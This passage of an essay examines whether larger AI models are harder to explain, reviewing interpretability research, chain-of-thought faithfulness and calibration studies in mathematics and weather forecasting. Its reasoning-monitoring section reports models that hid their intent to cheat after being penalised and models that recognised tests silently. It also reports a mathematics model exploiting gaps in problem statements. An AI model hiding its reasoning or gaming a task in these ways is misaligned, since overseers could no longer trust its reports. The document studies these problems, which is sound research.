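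A full description of a larger model therefore has to be longer, and the description researchers had of GPT-4 left out much of what made it better than weaker models. This supports the critics' claim about transparency more strongly than the tests on image classifiers do. But the larger models presumably also knew more, and Gao and colleagues expected a capable model to need many features because it has learned many concepts. A description can be longer for this reason even if each part of it is equally easy to understand.

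Adding more latents may not be enough. The formula that best fitted the results included an error that would remain however large the autoencoder became, perhaps because some of the activity is noise or has a structure that a sparse list can't capture. A small error also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible state and rebuild the activations perfectly without explaining anything.

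In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the latent. Its scores on this task rose with the size of the Pythia model, so latents in larger models appeared easier to explain.

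The scores also rose with size when Heap and colleagues replaced the trained parameters with random numbers. The random versions scored lower than the trained version in the smallest model, but about the same in the largest. Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, in which the researchers kept the trained parameters but replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared. A latent in a random network can respond consistently to a single word, which makes it easy to explain even though it reveals nothing about learned computation.

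Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rise because the autoencoders had 64 latents per model dimension, which gave larger models larger autoencoders with more specific latents. In the later layers of the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The explanation score did not capture this difference, so its rise with size is not evidence that larger models are more transparent.

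### Facts that become easier to read

Researchers can also look for a particular piece of information inside a model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of places, people, works and news stories and recorded the internal activations. They then fitted a probe, here a weighted sum of the activations, to predict where each place is or when each event happened. The table gives $R^2$ on names the probe had not seen.

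| What the probe predicts | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location, places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location, places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, books and films | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

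Every result improved with size. The three models come from one family, and each was trained on about two trillion tokens, so this is a fairly clean comparison of sizes. More complicated probes did barely better than weighted sums, which suggests that the models store the information in a simple form. The Pythia models, trained on 300 billion tokens, did much worse than the Llama models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the difference in training data was responsible.

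The larger models may just have learned more facts. The improvement was biggest for New York addresses and headlines, which are obscure enough that a smaller model may never have learned them. The probe for the largest model also used twice as many activations as the probe for the smallest.

A probe can predict locations well without finding anything like a map. If a model records only which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country lies and put every town near its country's centre. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. On the omitted countries, the error was 0.170 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.156 for the one with 13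 billion and 0.164 for the one with 70 billion. The probes had learned something about general geography, but the largest model had almost no advantage on this stricter test. On omitted boroughs of New York, all three were close to chance.

Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on the model's answers, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses their data with a more flexible probe that can trace curved patterns, but only in the 7-billion-parameter model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of size.

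In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined how many neurons a feature needs. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They limited each probe to a few neurons and lowered the limit step by step to one. On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models, which should make them easier to find. The trend was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech hardly changed, and some of the simplest features, such as capital letters or spaces, were more concentrated in the smallest models.

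Gurnee and colleagues think some features become harder to locate because larger models split them. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphasis in online posts, with no single neuron for all capitalized words.

Finding a neuron with a clear role also explains less of a larger model's behaviour. Switching off one neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. An explanation that named this neuron would be correct, but the larger model can predict French text almost as well without the neuron.

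### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives users an explanation they can read without special tools. This explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes out first. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, and checked whether the answer changed. To study the effect of size, they compared answers given with and without reasoning by models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. If the answer is the same either way, the reasoning probably wasn't needed to produce it. On most tasks, as models grew beyond 13 billion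 parameters, their answers depended less on the reasoning. Addition problems showed a similar pattern, and answers also depended less on the reasoning when problems were easier.

Comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning mainly measures whether the model needs to reason in writing, though people often take the results as evidence that larger models' explanations are less honest. A person who knows from memory that 7 × 8 is 56 can still correctly explain why. Accuracy also affects the measure. A model that is right on 90% of questions both with and without reasoning must give the same answer on at least 80% of them, while one that is right on 40% could change its answer on every question.

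Bentham, Stringham and Marasović raised a similar objection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). They reproduced the size trend in other model families under some conditions. But small models often choose the same option, such as the first, whatever the question. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74), and they doubted that it measured faithfulness at all.

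Later tests check whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Both figures are low, but they are higher than those for earlier models from the same companies that were not trained to reason at length. R1 shares a base model with V3, the earlier DeepSeek model, so its advantage came from post-training and not from additional parameters.

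Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but hid its intent, and the researchers advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning. In October 2026, Google described a similar case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty apparently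 taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there. The number of parameters did not change, so this loss of transparency came from training rather than size.

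## Attempts to reverse-engineer large language models

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, so researchers also study its internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. They identify the parts involved in a behaviour, describe what each part computes, and alter those parts to check whether the output changes as predicted. Since 2023 they have explained several behaviours of large language models this way, some in detail. Nobody has explained a whole large model, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treat that as their main goal.

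### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Most early studies of circuits in language models used small models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, focusing on how it produces the letter of the right option after identifying that option. Two smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this.

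| Parameters | Accuracy, scored by letter | Accuracy, scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than that when scored by text, so it had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into a letter. Studying the smaller models would not have revealed the mechanism. (Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the step isn't inherently hard and that multiple-choice questions are just rare in the training data.)

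Chinchilla is a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Each of its 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its final scores from that total. Apart from an overall scaling factor, each letter's score is therefore the sum of contributions from about 5,200 components. Across 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter.

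The researchers used activation patching to check that these components carry the answer. Suppose the answer to one question is B and the answer to another is D. They ran Chinchilla on the first question and saved the outputs of the 45 components, then ran it on the second question with the saved outputs in place of the new ones. If those components determine the letter, the model should now answer B. Across many such pairs, patching recovered most of the model's usual accuracy on the questions the saved outputs came from.

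Some of Chinchilla's attention heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of two lists of numbers, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. Other heads first move information about the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. The correct-letter heads turn this information into a query that matches the key of the corresponding letter. Lieberum and colleagues could compress these queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer pointed towards the matching corner.

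This suggested that the heads represent something general, such as "second item in a list". If so, they should also work with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made no real difference. But with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed queries and keys had only a third to a half of the expected effect on the model's loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation therefore fits ordinary exam questions well but other lists only partly.

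The study did not examine how Chinchilla works out which option is right, the part that requires knowledge, and it used only six subjects in which the model did particularly well. It is also unclear why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when the researchers patched them one at a time. One guess is that later parts of the model weaken scores that are too strong, as a form of confidence calibration, but Lieberum and colleagues did not test this.

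### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The Chinchilla study started from one task, whereas *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) set out to list the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The team trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

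Many of the features had recognisable subjects, such as a city, a chemical element or a type of programming error. They often responded to the same subject in different languages and in both text and images. Anthropic describes a Golden Gate Bridge feature that responded to discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether features affect the model's behaviour by setting them to chosen values while Claude was producing text. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising a feature for coding errors made the model predict an error message for a program that had no error. Lowering it on a faulty program made the model predict the output a correct program would have given.

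These interventions show that the features influence the output, but they are weaker evidence that the names are right. The critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the feature's strongest activations. Raising a feature to ten times its maximum therefore reveals little about what it does at the low levels at which it usually operates.

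The list was also incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of that autoencoder's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so adding more features was an inefficient way to fill the gaps. Even a complete list of one layer's features wouldn't explain how the model combines them to reach an answer.

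### One prompt traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues connect features into a path from the prompt to the answer. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. They then build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs.

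For a single prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns as they were in the original model and add error terms wherever the replacement's results differ. The input to any feature $t$ is then a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t} + e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature (or the representation of a word in the prompt), $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$, and $e_t$ is the contribution from the error terms. If two earlier features contribute 5 and 3 and the errors contribute 2, the known features account for 80% of the input to $t$. The researchers draw the strong connections as arrows to make an attribution graph, then simplify it by grouping related features by hand.

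They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered Austin. The graph showed these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas.
2. The words "capital" and "state" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
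3. The Texas features and the capital features together activated features that favour the word "Austin".

A weaker connection also ran directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph could be misleading because it describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered Sacramento. With features for Georgia, it answered Atlanta. The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step and hadn't just memorised that questions about Dallas go with Austin.

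The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, Anthropic says the method reveals only "a part of what happens". Analysing one prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Lieberum and colleagues were studying that question in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, so applying the method to the same multiple-choice task would miss the task's central step.

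### From one case to a whole model

The well-tested Dallas example is enough to refute the claim that the inside of a large commercial model is entirely beyond explanation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also describes how Claude, when writing rhyming verse, first settles on the word that should end the line and then finds words that lead up to it. This shows that a model trained to predict one token at a time can still plan ahead.

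A case study cannot show that the mechanism it finds is the only one. Haiku had two routes to the same answer within a single prompt, since there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and other wordings may involve further routes. This matters for safety, where people usually want to know that something is absent. If researchers trace a model's advice on one investment question and find no deception, the model may still deceive users on another.

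Researchers also can't infer much about the rest of the model from a run of successes. If they picked ten behaviours at random and explained all of them, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of behaviours would resist explanation, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. In practice, researchers choose simple tasks on which they expect to succeed, so even this conclusion doesn't follow. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found that most research addresses fragments of the problem and falls short of a full picture of any network.

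Applying a result to a different model also requires assuming that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call the universality hypothesis in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Without this assumption, researchers would have to start again with every new model. One limit of the assumption appears in Chinchilla, whose two smaller versions lacked the ability that the correct-letter heads provide.

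### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

The studies of Claude treat features as the basic parts of a model. If they are, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Their autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B and differed only in their random starting point, but just 30% of the features matched. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a definitive list of what the model uses.

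Their result means that a feature's absence from one list is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. It doesn't invalidate the tests on Claude, because an intervention can show that a feature has an effect whether or not another training run would find that feature.

Autoencoders also lose information. Gao and colleagues found that inserting one into GPT-4 cut its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated losses at least as large for the autoencoders available at the time. Bushnaq added that tracing circuits requires inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which may degrade the model further.

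In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples. A simple probe on the model's raw activations was almost perfect. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

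This is strong evidence against using autoencoders for jobs that a probe can do. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it can't reveal a problem nobody has thought to look for. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding such problems.

### A return to neurons

Some researchers argue that the field gave up on single neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) retrained GoogLeNet, an early image classifier, with newer design improvements but the same size and data. Nearly all the neurons in the new network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable, which suggests that the original's design made its neurons hard to interpret.

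Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also argues that neurons which seem to have unrelated functions usually started with one function and then acquired related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that this figure depends on the choice of several thresholds.

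A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model was 95% accurate at telling a passage that activated the neuron from a random one.

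That last test is fairly easy, because a vague description is often enough to rule out random text. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activity with values predicted from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, the predicted values repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, because it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

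Readable neurons don't make a whole model readable if it uses a great many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, compared with 14,000 for the smallest, even though it needs a smaller share of its neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the Goodfire results depend on which texts the researchers used. An explanation is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters would like tests on nonsense text, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get round its safety training.

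### Training models to be readable

Developers can also design a model to be easier to explain from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights, which set the strength of connections between neurons, to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

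One task was to close quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. The researchers removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task, leaving a circuit of a handful of units. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. To check this, the researchers fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task, but it failed when they fixed only the units in the circuit.

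Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, so a larger sparse model could predict as well as a smaller one while having simpler circuits. Critics of large networks would expect the opposite, though most of the extra parameters are zeros, and only the number of connections in use matters for an explanation.

The researchers could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, far fewer than in any commercial language model. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. This makes the approach better suited, for now, to studying how language models work than to replacing the ones people use. The team also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

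### Full understanding, partial tools or automation

Fazl Barez and colleagues describe six approaches to this research in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Three of them are at the centre of the current dispute: working towards a complete account of a model's mechanisms, building partial tools for particular problems, and automating the work. (The others study how mechanisms form during training, trace behaviour back to its causes, and train models to explain themselves.)

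The argument for full understanding is that partial methods may miss something dangerous. A model that hides its aims would behave well in tests, and its developers might not know which internal signal to look for. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from incomplete explanations as one of the field's risks. If researchers have explained 90% of a model's activity, a dangerous mechanism could still be in the other 10%. Goodfire's researchers are optimistic that complete explanations are achievable because they think the basic parts are already readable.

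Supporters of partial tools reply that the complete account is a long way off and that it is hard to tell whether a given piece of research brings it closer. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions in its activations that represented this recognition, the model misbehaved more often. They learned something important about the tests without explaining the rest of the model.

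Anthropic's interpretability team, which carried out the Claude studies, has since made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers need to investigate actual incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems. Another is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey links this to growing capability, but without parameter counts for these models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

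Partial tools sometimes perform worse than simpler methods, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found with autoencoders. They were more useful for finding hidden behaviours that further training had given a model.

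Several hours of work per prompt is too slow for either aim, so automation could help. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both copies received a higher reward when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

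The drawback is that the reward depends on rebuilding the activation and does not directly require the description to be true or even readable. A fluent but wrong description could mislead more people than a list of numbers that nobody can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings on Opus 4.6 with independent methods, such as changing the prompt. Automation makes explanations much easier to produce, but people who want to rely on one still have to test it.

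## Evidence from systems in use

Mathematicians, weather services and hospitals use networks that nobody can fully explain, and they judge them mainly by their results. Their experience shows whether a network's confidence is useful for real decisions, but it seldom isolates the effect of size.

### Open problems in mathematics

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict which research problems in mathematics it could solve. The model was asked to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. By its own estimate, it had to have at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one in one or two focused sessions. On August 12, 2026, it gave each conjecture a probability of success. Copies of models from the same family then worked on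 all 100 until September 1, with access to published papers and computing tools.

The researchers later excluded 13 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false statements. The wording of the other two left out a condition, and the model's answers relied on that omission. One answer set a parameter to zero, which made an equation hold automatically without solving the intended problem.

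The model settled 9 of the remaining 87 problems. The proof-checking program Lean accepted all nine proofs, though they took some facts as given where Lean's library lacked a geometric concept. Solving nine open research problems in three weeks is a considerable achievement, but the forecasts implied the model would solve about 54.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
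| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The average forecast was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Temperature scaling cannot lower such forecasts below 0.5, so it would have left an ECE of at least 0.397. Post-training often causes overconfidence in language models, but a study of one finished model can't show whether it did so here.

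The forecasts were much better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician with time for only 17 of the 87 problems could have picked the 17 that the model rated at 0.75 or higher. Those included four of the nine it solved, while 17 chosen at random would have included about 1.8 on average. This choice depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't matter that they were all far too high. Subtracting 0.513 from every forecast would have cut the Brier score to about 0.087, slightly better than the 0.093 for giving every problem the true average of 10.3%. Nobody could have known beforehand how much to subtract, but the improvement shows that most of the error came from the forecasts being too high on average.

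The evidence for good ranking is weaker than the AUROC suggests. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues repeated the analysis with related problems kept together, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). They also didn't hold effort per problem constant, so the model may have worked longer on the problems it rated highly.

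The model listed only problems it rated at 50% or more, so we can't tell from the study how many solvable problems it passed over, or whether its low forecasts are more accurate than its high ones. The request may also have inflated the forecasts, since a model that has to list 100 problems above a threshold may overrate weaker candidates to fill the list. Nearly half of the forecasts were just above the threshold, between 0.50 and 0.59.

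When the model failed, it had often treated a promising simplification as nearly a proof. For instance, it reduced the problem it rated at 0.90 to a set of inequalities but could not prove them.

Opacity did little harm in this case, because Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of what produced it. Overconfidence wasted computing time but did not lead anyone to accept a false theorem. However, Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. The answers that exploited missing conditions were correct as formal mathematics, so someone had to notice that they did not solve the intended problems.

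### How forecasters check an ensemble

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. They usually express uncertainty with an ensemble, which in meteorology means many forecasts for the same period that differ in their starting conditions or in random choices inside the model. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict frost, the ensemble gives frost a 30% chance.

To check calibration, forecasters compare how much the members differ with how far their average turns out to be from the actual weather. For $n$ members, *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) gives the ratio as

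$$\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}},$$

where spread is the standard deviation among the members and error is the root mean square error of their average. In an ideal ensemble, the actual weather behaves like one more member. The error is then slightly larger than the spread, because the average of $n$ members is itself slightly off, and the square root corrects for this. The ratio should therefore be 1. If 50 members typically differ by 2°C but their average is typically wrong by 3°C, the ratio is about 0.67, and the ensemble is overconfident.

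A ratio of 1 is not enough to show that an ensemble is good. An ensemble can be overconfident in the mountains and underconfident over the sea and still have a ratio of 1 overall. One that picked past days at random from the same season would also score close to 1, though it would be of little use. Forecasters therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

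Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that a quantity such as temperature will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the value that occurs. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds, and it is also a proper scoring rule.

### AI ensembles in daily use

GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from 40 years of reconstructed global weather. It makes each step of a forecast by refining random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so repeated runs produce an ensemble of different forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GenCast*, 2023) compared it with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then the leading system. GenCast had a significantly better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of how well probabilistic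 forecasts match what happened, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The spread of its ensemble was usually close to its forecast error, a sign that its uncertainty estimates were about the right size.

Price and colleagues also made an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier AI model, by varying its starting conditions, and this ensemble was consistently overconfident. GraphCast's training minimised squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes, so its forecasts were too smooth and too similar. GenCast's training instead rewarded realistic samples of what might happen.

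On July 1, 2025, ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into daily operation alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) reports improvements of up to 25% for conditions above the surface and better forecasts of surface temperature, but worse forecasts of surface wind. A later ECMWF newsletter reports that errors are typically 5–15% lower for forecasts a few days or more ahead.

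AIFS ENS is somewhat underconfident for many variables, whereas critics expect overconfidence. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because it uses the same variations in starting conditions as the physics-based ensemble, and those variations suit a model with larger errors. The system also has some odd faults, such as traces of rain or snow in deserts and occasional false cold spells around the Red Sea. These would be hard to guess from its good average scores, but forecasters can find them by comparing its output with observations.

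### Record-breaking weather

A network that forecasts well on average might still do badly in weather more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), using three AI models that each give a single forecast. They collected cases from 2020 that broke the local 1979–2017 record for that calendar month, including 162,751 cases of record heat. One heatwave counts many times because it breaks records at many places and times. ECMWF's physics-based model was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, although the AI models usually did better on ordinary days. The more a temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their training data had set a soft upper limit.

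Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was unfair. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 40°C and an 80% chance of 30°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 32°C, which is 8°C too low if the temperature reaches 40°C, even if the model had the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model predicts one possible course of the weather rather than the average, so it will look better in a test limited to record-breaking days.

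They therefore compared ensembles, using surface temperatures over land in 2022. The AI systems were the operational version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2. The table gives results for forecasts of record heat three days ahead, including those from a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which many weather services apply.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble | Records observed for every 100 forecast |
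|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 148 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 72 |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 97 |

The physics-based ensemble gave record heat too little probability, and after correction it gave too much. Both AI ensembles were close to calibrated. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

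These results depend partly on what counts as the true temperature. Forecasters reconstruct past weather from observations and a physics-based model, and two standard reconstructions contained about 796,000 and 623,000 heat records for 2022, of which only 317,000 appeared in both. When the forecasts were scored against the second reconstruction, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and at some times of day the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. Wessel and colleagues then scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were again better, by 7–19%. But half of the station records were still hotter than every AI member's forecast, compared with just over 60% for the physics-based ensemble.

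This is good evidence that AI ensembles can give trustworthy probabilities for record heat, but it covers only one variable in one year. It also doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues had tried shifting each model's forecasts up and down, which should partly offset a tendency towards the average. The physics-based model still balanced missed records and false alarms better. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have similar trouble extrapolating. Wessel and colleagues don't rule that out, and they leave open how well such ensembles predict unprecedented cyclones and rainfall.

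### The case for interpretable models

A weather service can correct a model after a week of bad forecasts. In breast cancer screening, a missed tumour may not be found for two years, so there is more reason to understand a system before using it.

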